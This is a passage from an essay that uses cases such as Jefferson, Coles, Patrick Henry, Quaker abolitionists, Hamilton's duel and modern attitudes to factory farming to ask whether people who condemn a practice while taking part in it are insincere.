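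The legal excuse was partly true. The Nomini Hall Slave Legacy's *Nomini Hall Historical Timeline* notes that Virginians could free slaves without government approval from 1782. In 1806 the state began requiring newly freed people to leave within twelve months. This was a serious obstacle because it could force people to choose between freedom and their families, but it did not exist for the first 24 years. During that time another Virginian planter, Robert Carter III, drew up a plan to free 452 people. Christ Church's *Robert Carter III's 1791 Deed of Gift* quotes his explanation that slavery was "contrary to the true Principles of Religion and Justice". His children and neighbours fought the plan in court and lost.

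In his letter of 26 September 1814, Coles answered Jefferson's excuse about his age. He wrote that Benjamin Franklin had been just as active when he was older than Jefferson, and that only old men with great reputations had enough influence to change public opinion.

Jefferson's answer to Coles is better evidence of his convictions than his slaveholding is. Coles had asked him for a plan for emancipation and the use of his name. Jefferson could have given both without freeing any of his slaves. He would have lost some popularity and a quiet retirement, but he had no more elections to win. Since he refused even this, he probably cared less about ending slavery than he said.

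But this does not show that he secretly approved of slavery. He also believed that free black people could not live alongside white people, and someone who believes this can think slavery unjust and still oppose freeing everyone at once. The belief was racist and very convenient for a man in debt. A critic would have done better to challenge that belief than to tell him, as Huemer's Jefferson Caplan does, that deep down he knew slavery was fine.

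### Patrick Henry makes no excuses

Patrick Henry, the Virginian orator famous for demanding liberty or death, wrote in January 1773 to Robert Pleasants, a Quaker who had sent him an antislavery book. Henry called slavery "as repugnant to humanity as it is inconsistant with the Bible", then exclaimed that he himself owned slaves he had bought. He attributed this to the "general inconvenience" of living without them and added, "I will not, I cannot justify it."

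This is close to a textbook description of weakness of will. He also observed that every thinking, honest man rejects slavery in theory but few do so in practice. He hoped that an opportunity to abolish it would come. Until then, he thought, owners should treat their slaves gently and leave their descendants both the slaves and an abhorrence of slavery.

Henry may have been exaggerating to please Pleasants, a Quaker. But someone who only wanted to be polite could have praised the book without mentioning his own slaves, whom Pleasants hadn't asked about, as far as the letter shows. So Henry was probably sincere. He still died a slaveholder 26 years later, though he could legally have freed his slaves during 17 of those years. "Inconvenience" is a bad excuse for keeping people in slavery, and his admitting it doesn't make it any better.

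In 1853 the abolitionist newspaper The Liberator reprinted the confession in *Opinions of Constitutional Fathers* as evidence of what the founders thought. A slaveholder who calls slavery wrong is speaking against his own interest, so owning slaves can make his words more credible, just as a smoker's habit can add weight to his warning that cigarettes are addictive.

Other Virginians of the period said much the same. Stratford Mail's *In/human Traffic* describes Arthur Lee, whose two antislavery essays circulated among abolitionists, as giving in to slavery in practice despite his aversion to it. Bishop James Madison, president of the College of William and Mary, told the young Coles that slavery "could not be justified on principle" and that Virginians could tolerate it only because it already existed and was hard to get rid of.

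### Coles before and after 1819

Coles also owned slaves when he wrote to Jefferson in 1814. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Edward Coles (1786–1868)*, he had decided at 21 never to own slaves. He hid this decision until he had received his share of his father's estate, which included a plantation and a dozen people, because he was afraid his family would stop the transfer. He put the plantation up for sale, and it stayed on the market for almost ten years. Meanwhile he worked as secretary to President Madison and kept a promise to his family not to tell the slaves, who numbered nineteen by 1819, what he was planning.

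Anyone who applied the belief premise at any time during those ten years would have concluded that he didn't mean it. He was scrupulous in other ways, had inherited these people as an adult, and held them year after year. But in April 1819, on two flatboats a few miles from Pittsburgh, he told seventeen of them they were free. The other two, elderly women whose husbands belonged to his relatives, had chosen to stay in Virginia. He gave land to three families and settled near them in Illinois.

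In 1814 Jefferson and Coles would have looked much the same to anyone who asked only what they said about slavery and whether they owned slaves. But Coles was trying to sell his land and had told his relatives what he meant to do, while Jefferson was advising him against it. People who intend to change their lives usually have to make preparations, and a critic judging someone's sincerity should look for them.

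Coles's case also shows how much a person could lose by acting on the belief. In his first letter to Jefferson, Coles wrote that his decision had forced him to leave his native state "and with it all my relations and friends". Very few planters would have accepted that loss, and it would be rash to conclude that all the rest were lying about slavery. In 1831 Coles urged former President Madison to free his slaves in his will, which would have required no sacrifice from Madison while he lived. Madison left them to his wife instead.

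### Quakers and sugar

Individual Quakers condemned slavery long before the Quakers as a body gave it up. In 1688 four members in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against it that appealed to the Golden Rule. Many Quakers went on buying slaves for decades.

Benjamin Lay broke with slavery as completely as anyone did. He lived in a cave-like cottage near Philadelphia, made his own clothes, and refused to eat or wear anything he knew slaves had produced. At a large Quaker meeting in 1738 he ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice, splashing the people sitting near him. Nobody could call him a hypocrite, but he still didn't win the argument, and the Quakers threw him out of the meeting and disowned him. Slaveholders who could dismiss a man like Henry as insincere could still dismiss Lay by calling him mad.

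John Woolman of New Jersey was gentler and more persuasive. He is also a good test of the belief premise because he was unusually scrupulous. As a young man he worked for a shopkeeper who told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He recalled in his journal that he felt uneasy but gave way "through weakness", though he told both his employer and the buyer that he thought slave-keeping inconsistent with Christianity. He later refused to write such documents, and when he stayed with slaveholders on his travels, he insisted on paying the slaves who had served him. He was one of the most committed opponents of slavery in America, so it would have been a mistake to judge his sincerity by the bill of sale.

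In 1758, shortly before Lay died, Woolman and his allies persuaded the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the main Quaker body in the region, to act against members who bought or sold slaves. In 1776 it told local meetings to disown members who would not free the slaves they held. Freeing slaves before then might have made a Quaker look eccentric to other Quakers, but now members who refused to do it lost their religious community.

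British opponents of the slave trade tried to make it easy for everyone to act on their view. After Parliament rejected abolition in 1791, the pamphleteer William Fox called on people to give up sugar from the West Indies. He calculated that a family using five pounds a week would save one person from slavery or murder by going without it for 21 months. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people joined in. Most of them presumably still wore cotton, much of it also grown by slaves, so even the boycotters fit Huemer's description. But it would be absurd to call them insincere, since they had given up something they liked for the sake of people they would never meet.

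### How defenders of slavery used the charge

In January 1845 James Henry Hammond, who had just finished a term as governor of South Carolina, answered a circular that Clarkson, now in his eighties, had addressed to American Christians. In *Slavery in the Light of Political Science* (1845), he copied out extracts from British parliamentary reports. The extracts described boys of eight to twelve in coal pits near Brampton, who crawled on all fours and dragged loaded barrows sixty yards, sixty times a day. Children of five or six worked for fourteen to sixteen hours in calico printing, and 40,000 people in Liverpool lived in cellars. Hammond told Clarkson to raise these people to the level "of American slaves at least" before he meddled abroad, and quoted Christ's denunciation of the Pharisees as hypocrites.

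The reports were shocking, and rich people in Britain had good reason to be ashamed of what they described. But Hammond could cite them because Parliament had ordered an inquiry and published the results, and in 1842 it had banned women and young boys from working underground. The reports also had no bearing on whether slavery was wrong, because if a child in a coal pit was worse off than a slave in South Carolina, that was a reason to get the child out of the pit.

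Hammond's comparison with land is closer to a real argument. He said that English estates went back to a violent conquest and that New England abolitionists farmed land that had belonged to slaughtered Indians, yet nobody expected the owners to give it back. Like Whately's sportsman, he was asking his critics to explain the difference, in this case why it should matter how slaveholders' ancestors had acquired their slaves. They could have answered that a slave, unlike a field, has a claim to freedom however the owner acquired him. The comparison was more awkward for them as a challenge to their ownership of their farms.

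Hammond also conceded something that undermines the belief premise. He asked Clarkson to suppose that all Southerners "thought of slavery precisely as you do". Even then, he said, they would not give up slaves worth a thousand million dollars and lose as much again in the value of their land, because no people had ever surrendered such a sum for an argument. He had a motive to exaggerate, since he wanted Clarkson to give up, and Carter and Coles show that he did. Still, he thought that a whole society could be convinced that slavery was wrong and continue to practice it, and if he was right, the fact that a society kept slaves could hardly prove that it didn't believe slavery was wrong.

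He called slavery "a moral and humane institution" and dismissed Jefferson's claim that all men are born equal as "ridiculously absurd". Many Southern writers of his generation had stopped defending slavery as a necessary evil and begun to call it a positive good. Huemer worried that his fictional Jefferson might respond to a charge of hypocrisy by endorsing slavery, and a large part of the South's ruling class did change its principles to match its conduct. Profits from cotton contributed to this change, and resentment of abolitionists may have as well.

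Slaveholders' allies attacked motives as well. In 1824 the West India Association of Liverpool published *The correspondence between John Gladstone and James Cropper*, a newspaper debate about slavery and about importing sugar from India. In the preface, the association told readers that Cropper was "an East India Merchant", implying that he stood to gain if people stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. This was a fair reason to check his figures. But Gladstone, who owned plantations in the West Indies, stood to lose by the same change, and the association admitted in the preface that it was itself "interested in the subjects of the discussion". Readers who discounted both men equally would have had only their arguments to judge by.

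### Hamilton's duel

Duelling differs from slavery because the critics who took part risked their own lives. In the summer of 1804 Vice President Aaron Burr demanded that Alexander Hamilton, the former Treasury secretary, apologise for every insult in their fifteen-year rivalry. The Library of America (2024) describes the demand as deliberately impossible, meant to force a fight. Hamilton refused, and the night before the duel he wrote down his reasons for going through with it.

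Most of the statement Alexander Hamilton wrote before his duel with Aaron Burr argued against fighting it. He said that his religious and moral principles were strongly opposed to duelling, that he loved his wife and children, that his creditors might lose money if he died, and that he felt no ill will towards Burr apart from politics. The National Park Service adds that he expected to "hazard much" and possibly gain nothing. Yet he thought the duel was "impossible for me to avoid", according to the text printed in a newspaper that month and quoted in Rare Newspapers' *They put it in print…* (2015). He expected the country to need him in some future crisis, and believed he would be useful then only if he showed "a conformity with public prejudice in this particular".

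Hamilton had a reputation to protect and knew that people would read his statement if he died, so some scepticism is reasonable. But he also wrote letters for his wife to open only after his death, which the Library of Congress (2016) describes as explaining his determination to spare Burr's life. If he planned to let Burr shoot at him without shooting back, he had not simply accepted the custom of duelling. Hamilton did fire, and his bullet hit a tree. Historians still argue about whether he missed on purpose.

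If Hamilton meant what he wrote, he thought duelling was wrong but believed he had a stronger reason to fight, so it would be a mistake to infer from the duel that he approved of duelling. His reason depended on other people, because a gentleman who refused a challenge lost the respect of other gentlemen, even if many of them privately disliked duelling as much as he did. One refusal would not have changed the custom. Lyman Beecher, a Presbyterian minister, saw this and in 1806 urged Christians not to vote for duellists. If enough of them had agreed, a politician in Hamilton's position would have had to refuse challenges to stay useful.

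### Moscow's reply about lynching

During the twentieth century, Soviet officials and newspapers answered American criticism by pointing to racism in the United States so often that "And you are lynching Negroes" became a punchline in Soviet jokes. Researchers at the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama counted more than 3,400 black victims of lynching between 1882 and 1968. American leaders spoke for freedom and equality abroad while many states kept black children out of white schools.

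Pointing to American lynchings was worthless as a defence of the Soviet government, because a lynching in Georgia is no evidence about a labour camp in Siberia. But it may have done some good in America. The legal historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that worry about foreign opinion helped to turn the federal government against segregation. In its December 1952 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and quoted the secretary of state on the damage abroad. When the court ruled against segregation in May 1954, the government's radio station Voice of America broadcast the news within an hour. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to protect black pupils in Little Rock and told the country that its enemies were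 "gloating over this incident".

The documents show that officials used this argument, but it is harder to tell how much difference it made. The court's opinion doesn't mention foreign affairs, and black Americans had been fighting segregation in court for many years before the Cold War. Government lawyers naturally used any argument that might work. Foreign criticism probably made Washington more willing to support a cause that others had built. The criticism also led officials to hide the problem. In 1950 the State Department took away the passport of Paul Robeson, a black singer who criticised American racism on his tours abroad.

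The Soviet reply made the injustice of segregation more damaging to American diplomacy, because the United States wanted the goodwill of newly independent countries in Asia and Africa. It gave nobody a new reason to think segregation was unjust. Hammond's Southerners had far more to lose by giving up slavery, which may be why similar accusations had so little effect on them.

### Opposing factory farms and buying meat

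In a 2017 survey of 1,094 adults by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 49 per cent agreed with the sentence "I support a ban on the factory farming of animals", and 47 per cent agreed with a similar sentence about banning slaughterhouses. In a 2023 Gallup poll, only 4 per cent of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1 per cent vegan. Americans have also been eating more meat. According to the Department of Agriculture, the supply of red meat and poultry rose from roughly 200 pounds per person in 2014 to about 225 in 2024.

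Agricultural economists at Oklahoma State University repeated the question about slaughterhouses in 2018 and again found 47 per cent in favour of a ban. When asked, nearly three-quarters of these supporters said they had been aware that there would be no meat without slaughterhouses. But the wording matters, since some people agree with almost any statement put to them. When another research group, Rethink Priorities, later asked in a more balanced way, well under a fifth supported a ban.

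A sincerity challenge would therefore be right about some of these people. They agreed to a sentence they had hardly thought about, so it would be odd to say that they firmly believe it and fail to live up to it. Others seem to be mistaken about what they eat. In the 2017 survey, three-quarters said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals, although the institute estimates that about 99 per cent of American farm animals live on factory farms. A shopper who thinks her chicken came from a humane farm can sincerely want to ban factory farms.

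Secret ballots give better evidence than polls, because voters know that the result may raise their own food prices. In 2016 nearly 78 per cent of voters in Massachusetts supported a ban on selling eggs and certain meat from tightly confined animals, and 63 per cent of Californians supported a similar one two years later. In 2022 the Swiss voted on whether to end factory farming over 25 years, and 37 per cent voted yes. Only about one Swiss person in twenty is vegetarian, so most of those who voted yes must have been eating meat.

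The more drastic proposals have done badly in America. In 2024 about 85 per cent of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large livestock farms, and about 64 per cent in Denver rejected one on slaughterhouses. Many meat-eaters seem to object sincerely to cages and crates. A smaller group seems to want to abolish the whole system, and the 49 per cent in the poll seems to overstate that group's size.

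### Why people go on doing what they condemn

Coles's own explanation for the apathy in Virginia was that "a mere passive principle of right" had to compete with "the weighty influence of habit and interest". People can give in to habit or interest and still sincerely hold the principle. But interest can also erode a belief over time, as it seems to have done among Southern planters, and a person may talk himself out of a view he sincerely held decades earlier.

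A law that prevents people from acting on a belief is an even better excuse, though only while it prevents them. Coles had to go to Illinois because of Virginia's law of 1806, but that law doesn't explain why Jefferson freed so few people before it passed.

Some practices continue because each person's choice depends on everyone else's. Chinese parents who thought foot-binding cruel still bound their daughters' feet, since a girl with natural feet might never find a husband. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that reformers ended the custom partly by having families pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A critic who goes along with such a custom may be entirely sincere, and asking her to sign a pledge like this is a simple way to find out.

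Slaveholders sometimes described their position in similar terms. Jefferson hoped that all masters would one day consent to a "total emancipation", and thought that owners should meanwhile improve conditions on their own plantations. But Carter didn't have to wait for other planters, because each person he freed was free whatever his neighbours did. One man could do a great deal of good alone by freeing slaves, as he could by giving to charity, so the excuse of waiting for others works much better for Hamilton than for slaveholders.

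People may also misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls *preference falsification* in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Suppose ten planters all privately think slavery wrong. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will if one other person has spoken, the third if two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. But if the first planter is slightly more timid and also waits for one other person, nobody speaks, even though all ten still think slavery wrong.

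Jefferson told Coles that he took the "general silence" about slavery as a sign of apathy. Kuran's account implies that he couldn't know this, because people also stay silent out of fear. Coles wondered whether his countrymen felt more than they admitted, and he had kept quiet in front of his family. Jefferson's refusal to speak may have helped keep others silent, which was why Coles wanted him to speak first.

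Where it is fashionable to condemn a practice, some people will condemn it without meaning it, which is also preference falsification. Someone who tells an interviewer that she opposes factory farming and then votes against every restriction on it may be an example. Of the explanations here, only this one supports a challenge to the speaker's sincerity. It is most plausible when the speaker loses nothing by condemning the practice and never acts on that condemnation, even in private.

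### The cases people remember

Every practice in these examples is either widely condemned today or has many critics. We remember Jefferson's inconsistency because nearly everyone now agrees with what he said about slavery and deplores what he did. When a practice's critics were wrong, few people record that those critics also took part in it.

The medieval Church taught that charging interest on a loan was a sin. Christian bankers charged it under other names, and some of them left money in their wills to repay borrowers. Cosimo de' Medici paid for the rebuilding of the monastery of San Marco in Florence, reportedly because he was uneasy about how he had made some of his fortune, but he kept on banking. He seems to have been as sincere as Patrick Henry, who condemned slavery and continued to own slaves. Most people today think that ordinary interest is harmless, so they would reject Cosimo's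 principle and see nothing wrong with his charging interest.

This matters for both Caplan and Huemer. Suppose historians could list 200 practices that people have condemned, half of them really wrong and half harmless. Suppose also that 98 of the wrong practices had critics who took part in them, as Huemer's conjecture would lead us to expect, and that 95 of the harmless ones did too. Someone who learned only that a practice had such critics should then think the chance that it was wrong is 98 in 193, or about 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent he started with. If only 50 of the harmless practices had such critics, the chance would rise to 98 in 148, or about 66 per cent, and the critics' inconsistency would be slight evidence that they were right. Huemer's conjecture is only about the wrong practices, and nobody has tried to count how many harmless ones had critics who took part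 in them.
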